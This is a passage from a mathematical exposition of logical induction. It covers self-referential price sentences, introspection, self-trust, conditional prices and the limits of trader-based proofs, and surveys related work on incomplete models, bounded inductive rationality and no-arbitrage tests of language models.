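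The deductive process may not settle the sentence "$\phi$ costs more than 70 cents on day 1,000" until long after that day. But a trader's order can depend on the day's prices, so on day 1,000 the trader can buy the sentence if $\phi$ costs more than 70 cents and sell it if $\phi$ costs less. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems about self-knowledge all rely on traders being able to bet on prices before the deductive process confirms them.

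### Sentences that depend on their own price

A sentence can also refer to its own price. The diagonal lemma, which Gödel used to prove incompleteness, applies to any property of sentences that the language of $\Gamma$ can express. It supplies a sentence that $\Gamma$ proves equivalent to the claim that this very sentence has the property. For a rational number $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, the lemma therefore gives, for every $n$, a sentence $\chi_n$ such that $\Gamma$ proves

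$$\chi_n \;\leftrightarrow\; \mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n)<p .$$

The sentence that motivated the continuity rule for traders was of this kind, with $p=0.5$. Unlike the liar sentence of classical logic, $\chi_n$ is not contradictory. Its truth value is settled once the market sets its price for day $n$. But that price is always wrong in a predictable direction, because a low price makes the sentence true and a high price makes it false.

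*Paradox resistance* is the theorem that $\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n)\to p$. Suppose $p=0.8$. If $\chi_n$ costs 70 cents on day $n$, it is true because its price is below 80 cents, and a trader who buys a share gains 30 cents once the deductive process has confirmed the price. If $\chi_n$ costs 90 cents, it is false, and a trader who sells a share keeps the 90 cents. In general, each share bought below 80 cents gains more than 20 cents, and each share sold above 80 cents gains more than 80 cents. Confirming the price may take a very long time, but the return-on-investment lemma allows for that delay.

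The proof in the 2016 paper applies affine coherence, the theorem that prices come to respect linear relations between sentences. In every consistent world $\mathbb{W}$,

$$\mathrm{Ind}_{1/n}\big(\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n)<p\big)\cdot\big(1-\mathbb{W}(\chi_n)\big)=0,$$

because the indicator is positive only if the price is below $p$, and in that case $\chi_n$ is true. The left side is the value of an affine combination with market-generable coefficients, so the price of that combination must tend to 0:

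$$\mathrm{Ind}_{1/n}\big(\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n)<p\big)\cdot\big(1-\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n)\big)\to 0 .$$

Now suppose that the price of $\chi_n$ is below $p-\varepsilon$ infinitely often. On all such days after day $1/\varepsilon$, the indicator is 1 and the second factor is more than $1-p$, so the product does not tend to 0, which is a contradiction. The same argument with $\mathrm{Ind}_{1/n}(\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n)>p)\cdot\chi_n$, which is also worth 0 in every consistent world, shows that the price cannot be above $p+\varepsilon$ infinitely often.

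*What would I do?*, a LessWrong post about simple agents that act on a logical inductor's predictions of their own choices, uses the same proof method. In its first example, a trader waits until a certain probability passes a threshold and then bets that the agent will go right, a bet that always wins.

### Four days in five

When $p=0.8$, the price tends to 80 cents, but each sentence is either true or false. Recurring unbiasedness, with all weights equal to 1, requires the average difference between price and truth value to keep returning arbitrarily close to 0. The average price tends to 0.8, so the frequency of true sentences must also keep returning arbitrarily close to 0.8, and if it converges, its limit is 0.8. Since $\chi_n$ is true exactly when its price is below 80 cents, the price must have been below 80 cents on about four days in five whenever the frequency is near 0.8.

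Suppose the price were always slightly below 80 cents. Every sentence would then be true, and a trader who bought one share a day would gain about 20 cents on each. If the price were below 80 cents only half the time, a trader who sold one share a day would receive about 80 cents a share and pay out 50 cents on average. Both traders would break even only if the price were below 80 cents 80% of the time.

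A trader cannot buy on the low days and sell on the high ones, because the price is too close to 80 cents. The proof of paradox resistance still works if one replaces the margin $1/n$ with $2^{-n}$, which a program can write in about $n$ symbols, so the price of $\chi_n$ is within $2^{-n}$ of 0.8 for all large $n$. A continuous order that switches from buying to selling over an interval of that width is therefore close to zero at the actual price. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a high-precision brain scanner who asks how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80% at 10 o'clock tomorrow. If you become confident that the claim is true, your confidence in it should drop, and if you become confident that it is false, it should rise. You end up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scan will show the claim to be true or false.

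The frequency of truth does converge to 80% on days chosen so far apart that a program has time to compute the market's price on one chosen day before the next. The answers then arrive in time for unbiasedness from feedback to apply.

### Introspection

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962 that someone who knows a thing should also know that they know it. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that this is clearly desirable, since a reasoner might have implicit knowledge and it is unclear where the chain of knowing that one knows should stop. Their own theorem concerns probabilities. Let $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$ be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, let $a_n$ and $b_n$ be market-generable probabilities, and let $\psi_n$ be the sentence "$a_n<\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)<b_n$". *Introspection* states that for every efficiently computable sequence of positive rational margins $\delta_n\to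 0$, there are errors $\varepsilon_n\to 0$ such that

- if $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$ lies between $a_n+\delta_n$ and $b_n-\delta_n$, then $\mathbb{P}_n(\psi_n)>1-\varepsilon_n$;
- if $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$ lies outside the interval from $a_n-\delta_n$ to $b_n+\delta_n$, then $\mathbb{P}_n(\psi_n)<\varepsilon_n$.

For example, let $\psi_n$ be "the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ is between 70 and 90 cents", and let the margin be 1 cent. If $\phi_n$ costs 75 cents and $\psi_n$ costs 60, a trader buys a share of $\psi_n$ and eventually gains 40 cents. If $\phi_n$ costs 70.4 cents, $\psi_n$ is still true, but the trader's indicator is 0.4, so it buys only 0.4 of a share. If $\phi_n$ costs 69 cents, $\psi_n$ is false and the trader sells a full share. Within the margin, the closer the price of $\phi_n$ is to a threshold, the less a trader can gain from a wrong price of $\psi_n$. The proof again applies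 affine coherence once for each half, with an indicator as the coefficient.

The paradoxical sentences show that the theorem would be false without margins. Let $\phi_n$ be $\chi_n$ with $p=0.8$, and let $a_n=0$ and $b_n=0.8$. For large $n$ the price of $\chi_n$ is above 0, so the sentence "$0<\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n)<0.8$" has the same truth value as $\chi_n$ in every consistent world. Its price therefore also tends to 80 cents, by affine coherence. Without margins, the theorem would instead require that price to be near 1 dollar on days when the sentence is true and near 0 on other days.

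Introspection also gives no guarantee for a single sentence on a single day. A market may price "$\mathbb{P}_{17}(\phi)>0.7$" badly on day 17 because its prices do not yet reflect how such sentences relate to $\phi$.

### Expected values of unknown quantities

To compare today's price with a future one, we need the market to estimate numbers as well as truth values. A *logically uncertain variable* is a formula for which $\Gamma$ proves that exactly one number satisfies it. Examples are the value of a slow computable function at 7, the number that is 1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 otherwise, and a future price. All the variables here have values between 0 and 1.

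The obvious estimate divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and multiplies the lower end of each interval by the price of the claim that the value lies there. But the market may not yet price these claims as mutually exclusive. If it prices the claims for ten equal intervals at 50 cents each, the estimate comes to 2.25, although the quantity cannot exceed 1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore start from a different formula for the mean of a random variable $V$ between 0 and 1, the integral of the probability that $V>x$ over $x$ from 0 to 1. The expected value of $X$ on day $n$ is

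$$\mathbb{E}_n(X)=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac1n\,\mathbb{P}_n\big(\text{“}X>i/n\text{”}\big).$$

On day 5, for example, the market might price "$X>0$" at 1 dollar and the claims that $X$ exceeds 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 at 90, 60, 30 and 10 cents. The expected value is the average of these five prices, 0.58. On any day $n$, it lies between 0 and 1 because it is an average of $n$ prices that are each between 0 and 1.

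An expected value is thus the price of a bundle with $1/n$ of a share in each of $n$ sentences. The coefficients add up to 1, so the theorems about bounded affine combinations apply. In any consistent world the bundle is worth $X$ with an error of at most $1/n$. Preemptive learning compares the prices of one fixed bundle on different days, but the bundle for day $n$ contains $n$ sentences and the bundle for a later day $m$ contains $m$. In every consistent world the two bundles differ in value by at most $2/n$. Garrabrant and colleagues use affine coherence to show that the difference between the two bundles' prices on day $m$ also vanishes as $n$ grows, whichever later day $m$ is.

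After that step, nearly every earlier theorem carries over to expected values. They converge, they are linear up to a vanishing error, and preemptive learning holds for them. The expected value of the variable that is 1 if $\phi_n$ is true and 0 otherwise approaches the price of $\phi_n$.

### Expecting no change on average

The first result about the market's own prices is that

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)\text{”}\big)-\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)\to 0 .$$

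The first price, in quotation marks, is an unknown quantity that the market estimates from a description of its own program. The second price is the number itself, which a trader's formula can use as a coefficient. Their difference is worth 0 in every consistent world, so its price tends to 0.

The second result concerns the future. Let $f$ be an increasing deferral function, which assigns to day $n$ a later day $f(n)$. *No expected net update* is the theorem that

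$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)-\mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\text{”}\big)\to 0 .$$

The price of $\phi_n$ today is close to the market's expectation of its price on day $f(n)$. The proof in appendix F of the paper has three steps.

1. On day $f(n)$, the first result applies to that day's price. The market's estimate of "$\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)$" is then close to the price itself. To use the result, one needs an efficiently computable sequence that has $\phi_n$ in position $f(n)$ and a contradiction in all other positions. The definition of a deferral function guarantees that a program can write it in time.
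2. A sentence written on day $n$ may have to describe $f(n)$ as "the output of this program on input $n$", because the number itself can have too many digits to write down. A sentence written on day $f(n)$ can use the digits. $\Gamma$ proves that the two descriptions refer to the same number, so the corresponding estimates agree on day $f(n)$ up to a vanishing error.
3. The combination "$\phi_n$ minus the quantity $\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)$" therefore has a price near 0 on day $f(n)$. Its highest price from day $n$ on is then at least about 0, and its lowest is at most about 0. Preemptive learning implies that its price on day $n$ is already near 0.

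The third step relies on the following trade. Suppose that $\phi_n$ costs 30 cents today and the expected value of its price on day $f(n)$ is 45 cents. A trader buys a share of $\phi_n$ and sells the bundle that represents its future price, which leaves 15 cents in hand. On day $f(n)$ the share and the bundle have nearly the same price, whatever it is, so the trader closes both positions at almost no cost and keeps the 15 cents whether or not $\phi_n$ is true.

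In ordinary probability theory, the corresponding fact is that today's probability equals the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each piece of evidence is. A detective who is sure that tomorrow's evidence will convince her of Miss Scarlet's guilt should already be convinced. A logical inductor's prices change because of new theorems and longer computation instead of new observations, but they follow the same rule in the limit. Prices can still move a long way. If the claim that a certain digit of pi is a 7 has a price of 10 cents, and the market will have computed the digit by day $f(n)$, the later price will be near 1 dollar or near 0, but the expected later price is still about 10 cents.

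### Self-trust

A theory such as PA cannot fully endorse its own methods. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if PA proves $\phi$, then $\phi$" only for sentences $\phi$ that it proves anyway. A logical inductor meets an approximate condition of this kind for its own future prices, including prices that rest on patterns instead of proofs. Let $p_n$ be market-generable rational probabilities, let $\delta_n$ be efficiently computable positive rational numbers, and write

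$$\alpha_n=\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\big(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)>p_n\big)$$

for the indicator that the later price exceeds $p_n$. *Self-trust* is the theorem that, up to an error that vanishes as $n$ grows,

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}\alpha_n\text{ if }\phi_n\text{ is true, otherwise }0\text{”}\big)\;\ge\; p_n\cdot\mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}\alpha_n\text{”}\big).$$

Suppose that $\phi_n$ costs 30 cents today, that $p_n=0.95$, and that the expected value of $\alpha_n$ is 0.2, so the market gives about a 20% chance that the price will later exceed 95 cents. The left side must then be at least $0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.19$. Dividing by 0.2 gives $\phi_n$ a probability of at least 95% conditional on its price later exceeding 95 cents, even though it costs 30 cents today. This division makes sense only if the expected value of $\alpha_n$ does not tend to 0.

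On day $f(n)$, a formula can calculate $\alpha_n$ from that day's prices, so the quantity on the left has an expected value of about $\alpha_n\cdot\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)$. Because $\alpha_n$ is 0 unless the price exceeds $p_n$, this product is at least $p_n\alpha_n$, which is about the right side. Preemptive learning extends the inequality from day $f(n)$ back to day $n$, as it did for expected prices.

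The theorem relates two of today's expectations. It does not establish that 95% of sentences whose price later exceeds 95 cents are true; the calibration theorems cover that question.

The proofs about self-knowledge use existing theorems instead of constructing new traders. Paradox resistance and introspection follow from affine coherence alone. The theorem about the expected value of the current price uses the version of affine coherence for expected values, and the theorems on no expected net update and self-trust use both that version and preemptive learning. The trades described above are those that the traders in the proofs of affine coherence and preemptive learning would make in these cases.

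### Why the threshold cannot be sharp

One might hope for a simpler form of self-trust, with an exact condition in place of the indicator:

$$\mathbb{P}_n\big(\phi_n\text{ and }\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\ge p\big)\;\ge\; p\cdot\mathbb{P}_n\big(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\ge p\big),$$

again up to a vanishing error. This version is false. Let $p=0.5$, and let $\phi_n$ be a sentence equivalent to "my price on day $f(n)$ will be below 0.5". The conjunction on the left contradicts itself, so its price tends to 0. By the argument for paradox resistance, the price of $\phi_n$ on day $f(n)$ tends to 0.5, and by preemptive learning its price on day $n$ does too. The condition "$\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\ge 0.5$" is equivalent to the negation of $\phi_n$, so its price on day $n$ also tends to 0.5. The right side therefore tends to 0.25, and the inequality would require 0 to be at least 0.25.

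The continuous version holds for the same sentences. If $\alpha_n$ is the indicator for a price above 0.5 on day $f(n)$, it is positive only when $\phi_n$ is false, so the left side tends to 0. The right side also tends to 0, because the price is so close to 0.5 relative to $\delta_n$ that $\alpha_n$ tends to 0. If the threshold is slightly lower, at $0.5-2\delta_n$ with $\delta_n\to 0$, the price on day $f(n)$ exceeds it by at least $\delta_n$ for all large $n$, so the indicator equals 1. The table gives the limits in the three cases.

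| Condition on the price on day $f(n)$ | Expected value of the condition | Expected value of the condition with $\phi_n$ true | What self-trust requires | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0.5, sharp | 0.5 | 0 | at least 0.25 | no |
| above 0.5, continuous | 0 | 0 | at least 0 | yes |
| above $0.5-2\delta_n$, continuous | 1 | 0.5 | at least 0.5 | yes |

In their shorter 2017 account, Garrabrant and colleagues describe the theorem as giving today's inductor only limited-precision access to its future prices. The inductor assigns $\phi_n$ a probability near 0 given the exact condition that its later price will be at least 0.5, and a probability of about one half given only that the price will be extremely close to 0.5. The first answer is correct because $\phi_n$ is certainly false if its later price is 0.5 or more, so a reasoner that met the sharp condition would get this case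 wrong.

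## The same method for conditional prices and other traders

Reading self-trust as a statement about conditional probability meant dividing one expected value by another. Garrabrant and colleagues define conditional prices in the same way. On day $n$, the price of $\phi$ given $\psi$ is

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi\mid\psi)=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\mathbb{P}_n(\phi\wedge\psi)}{\mathbb{P}_n(\psi)}\right),$$

or 1 if $\psi$ costs nothing. *Closure under conditioning* is the theorem that these prices form a logical inductor over the theory $\Gamma$ with $\psi$ added as an axiom. Every earlier theorem then holds for conditional prices without a new proof.

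The proof assumes that some trader exploits the conditional prices, and it assumes nothing else about that trader. It then converts the trader into one that exploits the original prices, which contradicts the logical induction criterion.

### A share that counts only if the condition is true

Nobody sells shares of "$\phi$ given $\psi$", so the converted trader builds one by buying one share of "$\phi$ and $\psi$" and selling $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi\mid\psi)$ shares of $\psi$. Suppose $\psi$ costs 50 cents and "$\phi$ and $\psi$" costs 20 cents, so the conditional price is 40 cents. The trader pays 20 cents for the share it buys and receives 20 cents for the 0.4 shares it sells.

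| $\psi$ | $\phi$ | Value of "$\phi$ and $\psi$" | Owed on 0.4 shares of $\psi$ | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 dollar | 40 cents | +0.60 |
| true | false | 0 | 40 cents | −0.40 |
| false | either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If $\psi$ is true, the result is the same as buying $\phi$ for 40 cents. If $\psi$ is false, the trader neither gains nor loses.

Let $T^\circ$ be a trader that exploits the conditional prices. The converted trader $T$ takes $T^\circ$'s order for each day and replaces every price with the formula for the conditional price and every share with a conditional share. In worlds where $\psi$ is true, $T$ has the same net worth as $T^\circ$, which is bounded below but not above. In worlds where $\psi$ is false, $T$ is always worth 0. Every world that is plausible for the enlarged theory is also plausible for $\Gamma$, so the unbounded gains also count in the original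 market, and $T$ exploits it.

### Small denominators and capped prices

Two details complicate this conversion. The first is division, because a trader's formulas can contain only reciprocals of the form $1/\max(1,x)$. The trader can therefore divide by $\max(\varepsilon,\mathbb{P}_n(\psi))$ for a fixed $\varepsilon$, which equals $\mathbb{P}_n(\psi)$ only on days when $\psi$ costs at least $\varepsilon$. If $\Gamma$ does not refute $\psi$, non-dogmatism gives $\psi$ a positive limiting price, so for a small enough $\varepsilon$, $\psi$ costs less than $\varepsilon$ on only finitely many days. The proof can correct the prices on those days, because changing prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market is a logical inductor. If $\Gamma$ refutes $\psi$, the theorem holds trivially, because from some day on no world is plausible for the enlarged theory and no trader can exploit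 any prices.

The second detail is that the conditional price is capped at 1. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market that does not yet price "and" correctly for two sentences $\phi$ and $\psi$. On day 17 it prices "$\phi$ and $\psi$" at 12 cents and $\psi$ at 1 cent. The ratio is 12, so the conditional price is 1 dollar, and the conversion depends on whether $T^\circ$ buys or sells.

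- If $T^\circ$ sells $\phi$ for 1 dollar, $T$ sells "$\phi$ and $\psi$" for 12 cents and buys 12 shares of $\psi$ with the money. If $\psi$ is true, it gains 11 or 12 dollars, while $T^\circ$ gains at most 1.
- If $T^\circ$ buys $\phi$ for 1 dollar, copying it would cost $T$ 11 or 12 dollars whenever $\psi$ is true. $T$ leaves the purchase out. It misses no profit, because $T^\circ$ has paid 1 dollar for something that is never worth more.

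$T$ has to reduce its purchases to zero continuously, so it phases them out as the ratio rises from 1 to $1+\varepsilon_n$. Here $\varepsilon_n$ is $2^{-n}$ divided by the larger of 1 and the maximum possible size of the day's order. $T$ then falls behind $T^\circ$ by at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, and by at most 1 dollar in total.

### A condition that grows every day

The theorem also covers an efficiently computable list of conditions $\psi_1,\psi_2,\dots$, where the prices on day $n$ are conditional on the first $n$ of them together. If the list is consistent with $\Gamma$, these conditional prices form a logical inductor over $\Gamma$ with the whole list added. Conditioning an inductor over pure logic on one more axiom of PA each day therefore gives an inductor over PA.

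When the condition grows over time, a world can satisfy its first nine sentences and violate the tenth. In that world, $T$ and $T^\circ$ have the same net worth up to day 9, apart from the small loss at the cap. All of $T$'s later trades are worth 0 there, so its net worth stays at its day 9 value, and the lower bound on $T^\circ$'s net worth still limits $T$'s losses.

Keeping the denominator away from zero now requires a stronger theorem, because the conjunction of the first $n$ conditions becomes harder to satisfy every day. Uniform non-dogmatism keeps the conjunction's limiting price above a single $\varepsilon > 0$ for every $n$. Preemptive learning then keeps its price on day $n$ above some fixed positive number, except on finitely many days.

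### Slower and faster traders

The converted trader must still write its orders in polynomial time. It can, because replacing each price in a polynomially long formula with another polynomially long formula gives a formula of polynomial length. The earlier proofs rely on similar facts about polynomial time.

| What a fast program must be able to do | Where the proofs use it |
|---|---|
| contain any fixed finite text | unknown thresholds and starting days; markets changed on finitely many days |
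| write out all its earlier orders again each day | running totals of shares held |
| substitute one formula into another | conditional prices |
| run a slow computation for $n$ steps on day $n$ | finding out which sentences the deductive process has settled; estimating complexity |
| combine many traders whose orders one fast program can write | the return-on-investment lemma and the lemma on parametric traders |

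Garrabrant and colleagues note that their construction would work equally well with linear-time traders, but the resulting market would lose some of the properties. They don't list which ones, though the proofs show some of them. The convergence trader's orders, at about $n\log n$ symbols, are too long for a linear-time trader to write. The trader that sells overpriced random-looking sentences takes on the order of $n^4$ steps as written, because it keeps checking which sentences the deductive process has settled.

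If the trader used in a proof no longer fits the time limit, the theorem may still hold, because there may be another trader that needs less computation. For instance, the non-dogmatism trader starts a new part every day. If part $k$ starts on day $2^k$ instead, the number of purchases to define by day $n$ falls from about $n^2/2$ to about $n\log_2 n$. The proof still works, because a price that tends to 0 is eventually below every part's threshold, however late that part starts.

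A stricter limit narrows the theorems about sequences of sentences. With a limit of $n^2$ steps, the proof of provability induction covers only theorems that a program can list that quickly. A looser limit lets the inductor learn more. No known method lets polynomial-time traders compute the digit of pi in position $2^n$ by day $n$, but exponential-time traders can compute it, so an inductor that resists them would price claims about these digits close to 0 or 1 on day $n$. The market would need even more time than its traders. No computable market can resist every computable trader, as we saw with the sentence about its own price. An uncomputable market could, but then the proofs about self-knowledge would fail, because they need $\Gamma$ to settle each price by a finite computation.

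The form of a trader's orders also matters. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that one could restrict traders to piecewise-linear functions of the prices, which rules out multiplying one price by another. The convergence trader still works under this restriction. It can buy the smaller of the indicator and the unused part of its limit, instead of their product, and its holding still reaches one full share whenever the price is low enough. The conversion for conditional prices does not work under the restriction, at least as written, because it divides one price by another.

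### Every inductor as a market

The existence theorem produces one logical inductor by merging all the traders. In *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, John Wentworth argues conversely that for every logical inductor there is a market of traders, including all the polynomial-time ones, whose purchases and sales cancel out at exactly the inductor's prices.

For a single trader $T$, Wentworth adds a counterparty $M$ that takes the opposite side of every order. If $M$ had unlimited money, the two could reproduce any prices, including foolish ones, so each participant gets a finite budget. In the market that always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, $T$ buys a share a day and $M$ loses 50 cents on each, so a 100-dollar budget runs out after 200 days. At prices that $T$ cannot exploit, $T$'s possible gains have an upper bound, and $M$ never runs out of money if its budget exceeds that bound.

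Wentworth extends the argument to infinitely many traders if their total budget is finite. That condition alone does not obviously bound the sum of their gains, but scaling down the $k$th trader until it can gain at most $2^{-k}$ dollars fixes this. The argument is also limited because $M$ cancels $T$ at every price, so although the inductor's prices balance the market, other prices would too.

Wentworth expects the technique to work for other definitions of exploitation. Abram Demski informally described one in response to the result that some trader exploits every market with unchanging prices. His weaker criterion, from unpublished work, accepts some constant markets. He also recalled a theorem, proved mostly by Sam Eisenstat, that if a method for turning the output of any deductive process into prices meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process, it also meets the original one.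 A constant market can then pass only because someone chose its prices with one particular process in mind. Demski was working from memory and said the theorem might need extra technical assumptions.

### Bets that a game settles

Logical inductors use plausible worlds to value shares in sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) replaces these worlds with a game that the logician Jaakko Hintikka used to explain the meaning of "there is" and "for all". The holder of a share of "there is an $x$ with property $p$" may exchange it for a share of "one of these numbers has property $p$", for any finite list the holder chooses. The holder of a share of "every $x$ has property $p$" must accept in exchange a share of "all of these numbers have property $p$", for a finite list that an opponent chooses.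 Once no quantifiers are left, a computation settles the claim, and the share pays 1 dollar or nothing.

Checking larger and larger finite ranges cannot replace the game. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a simple counterexample, the claim that some number is at least as large as every number. This is false, but it is true of the numbers up to any given bound.

Only cash counts toward exploitation in this market. The convergence trader profits in cash, so the old proof works almost unchanged and every price converges. If some computer program wins the game for a sentence against every other program, the sentence's price tends to 1. The proof uses a second trader, which buys the sentence whenever its price is below $1-\varepsilon$ and then plays the winning strategy. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes. If it is true, a program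 can answer any list of numbers by searching for larger pairs. If it is false, the opponent wins by naming a number beyond the last pair. So the price tends to 1 if the conjecture is true and to 0 if it is false, even if PA can neither prove nor refute it.

A logical inductor over PA would behave differently in that case, since non-dogmatism would keep its limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. The trader that enforces non-dogmatism gains only in imagined worlds and never receives any cash, so it cannot exploit the market here. Nothing follows about sentences for which neither side has a computable winning strategy. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that the limiting prices would not form an ordinary probability distribution. The rules allow a player to pass, and their very short proof of the second result does not explain how the holder of a "for all" share collects if the opponent passes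 forever.

One objection is that logical induction gives no information about how "there is an $x$ with property $p$" relates to its instances. This is too strong, because each instance implies the general claim, so by limit coherence the limiting price of the general claim is at least as high as that of any instance. But the instances do not give an upper bound on its price. PA refutes every claim that a particular string is a proof of a contradiction in PA, yet "PA is inconsistent" keeps a positive limiting price.

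### Gamblers with partial knowledge

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) applies the method to random observations instead of logic. A forecaster sees a sequence of observations and, after each one, announces a probability distribution over the whole future. Gamblers replace the traders and bet at the forecaster's odds.

The gamblers' knowledge is expressed as *incomplete models*, which are convex sets of probability distributions, meaning that every mixture of two members is also a member. An incomplete model describes some regularity of the world and leaves the rest open. For example, one model specifies only that every second observation repeats the one before it. Another specifies that each observation is 0, 1 or 2, and that each value has a probability of at least 10%.

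If a forecast lies outside the set, there is a bet that is fair according to the forecast but favourable according to every distribution in the set. For a convex set, this follows from the Hahn–Banach theorem, which provides a plane separating the forecast from the set. Suppose the forecaster in the second example gives the value 0 a probability of 5%. A gambler can then buy a ticket for 5 cents that pays 1 dollar if the next observation is 0. The ticket is worth at least 10 cents on average under every distribution that fits the model. Because the gambler profits only on average, the proof needs results about fair games of chance to show that the gambler's winnings would grow without limit.

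A fixed-point theorem again guarantees that there are forecasts at which all the gamblers together make no net profit. Kosoy concludes that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is one forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the true environment satisfies. In the first example, the forecast probability that the later observation in a pair matches the earlier one tends to 1, however erratic the unrepeated observations are. The result holds even if the environment's behaviour depends on the forecasts. As in logical induction, the forecaster learns a pattern without being able to predict the whole, but Kosoy's paper ignores limits on computing time.

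### Hypotheses that promise rewards

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but does not choose actions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar criterion to an agent that faces one decision after another. Each time, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then learns the reward of that option only. In place of traders there are *hypotheses*, fast programs that recommend an option each time and promise a reward for it. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis whenever the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. The criterion has two parts:

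- *No overestimation*: in the long run, the agent's estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- *Coverage*: if the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must also have tested it by following its recommendations, and on those tests the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

To prove that such an agent behaves well, one constructs a hypothesis that keeps its promises, since the agent can reject such a hypothesis only finitely often. Suppose that on day $t$ the agent can either take a sure reward $x_t$, which alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, or take a bet that pays 1 if the binary digit of pi in position $2^t$ is 1, and pays 0 otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the sure reward and promises $x_t$. The reward always equals the promise, so the hypothesis's record is always 0, and from some day on the agent's estimate is at least $x_t$.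 Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent's tests of this hypothesis are unrelated to the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average in those tests, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 too.

The estimates are now at least 0.49 on the days with a sure 0.3 and at least 0.7 on the other days, for an average of at least 0.595. Because the agent does not overestimate, it must earn at least that much on average. Always taking the sure reward or always betting earns only 0.5. The agent has to bet when $x_t$ is 0.3 and take the sure reward when it is 0.7, which earns 0.6. Promises closer to 0.5 rule out any lasting departure from this policy.

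As with logical inductors, self-reference doesn't cause a problem. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a choice between a sure reward of 0.5 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's own program would choose the sure reward, and 0 otherwise. A reasoner who knew everything would know its own choice and then want to make the other one. For the bounded agent, a hypothesis can recommend the sure reward and promise 0.5, and following it always yields that amount. The agent must therefore earn at least 0.5 on average. Since the other option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, the agent takes the sure reward nearly all the time.

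The properties that still hold concern rewards. If some option always guarantees a certain reward, the agent learns to earn at least that much, so it avoids Dutch books in the limit. It also learns to earn at least the mean reward of an option that pays at random. When two such agents play each other, they can converge to any pattern of play, including a coordinated one, that gives each at least what it could secure alone. The agent has no prices for sentences, so it has no property corresponding to limit coherence.

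### Traders who bet once

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies bounded traders to language models. Each trader may combine bets on only a few logically linked claims, such as a claim and its negation, and must profit in every possible world. In tests on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the probabilities a model gave within one question format were nearly coherent, but bets across formats or on negations made a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. These traders bet once on a finite list of claims, so they measure how incoherent a model is now and do not test whether it learns.

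## What the method cannot establish

An exploitation proof shows that if a market lacks a certain property, some efficiently computable trader exploits it. Conversely, if every logical inductor has a property, then a market without it is not a logical inductor, so by definition some efficiently computable trader exploits it. This holds even for theorems whose proofs seem to need more than a trader. For example, the proof that the universal semimeasure $M$ does not dominate the limiting prices used facts about computer programs. But if $M$ did dominate some market's limiting prices, those prices would give the separators probability 0, and the trader behind uniform non-dogmatism would exploit that market.

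The method fails to prove a property only if some logical inductor lacks it. Some desirable properties fail in every logical inductor, and others hold in only some. The method also cannot answer questions about things the definition doesn't mention, such as how much computation went into a price.

### One ruined day

Garrabrant and colleagues' example of a market with every price set to 0 on day 23 relies on a theorem they call *closure under finite perturbations*. Under this theorem, if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is.

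To prove it, let $N$ be the last day on which the two markets differ. Suppose for now that on each day up to $N$, both markets give a nonzero price to only finitely many sentences, as the market from the 2016 algorithm does. If a trader exploits the second market, we can convert it into a trader that exploits the first. The new trader makes no trades through day $N$. After that it copies the old trader's orders, but wherever an order refers to a price from day $N$ or earlier, it uses the second market's price. It can do this because its program can store those prices in a finite table.

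From day $N+1$ on, the two traders make the same trades at the same prices. Their net worths therefore differ only by the value of the old trader's first $N$ orders, which is bounded across all worlds because those orders involve a fixed number of shares. The old trader's net worth is bounded below but not above, so the new trader's is too. The argument also works with the markets swapped.

If a market prices "1+1=2" at 0 on a single day, a trader can buy $10^{100}$ shares for nothing that day. It can do this only once, so its gain is finite, and exploitation requires unbounded gains.

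The condition on the changed days is necessary, although Garrabrant and colleagues state the theorem without it. Their definition of a market lets a single day's price list give nonzero prices to infinitely many sentences, provided that a program can compute each price. Take a logical inductor and the paradoxical sentences $\chi_n$, each true exactly when that inductor prices it below 50 cents on day $n$. Change only the prices on day 1, so that every true $\chi_n$ costs 1 dollar and every false one costs nothing. A slow program can compute these prices, so the result is still a market. But on day $n$ a fast trader can use the day 1 price of $\chi_n$ to tell whether the sentence is true, and then buy or sell it at about 50 cents. The trader gains about 50 cents on every share, and if it keeps at most one share open at a time, it exploits the changed market. Changing one day's prices can therefore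 make a market exploitable if the new prices contain infinitely many answers that no fast program could find by itself.

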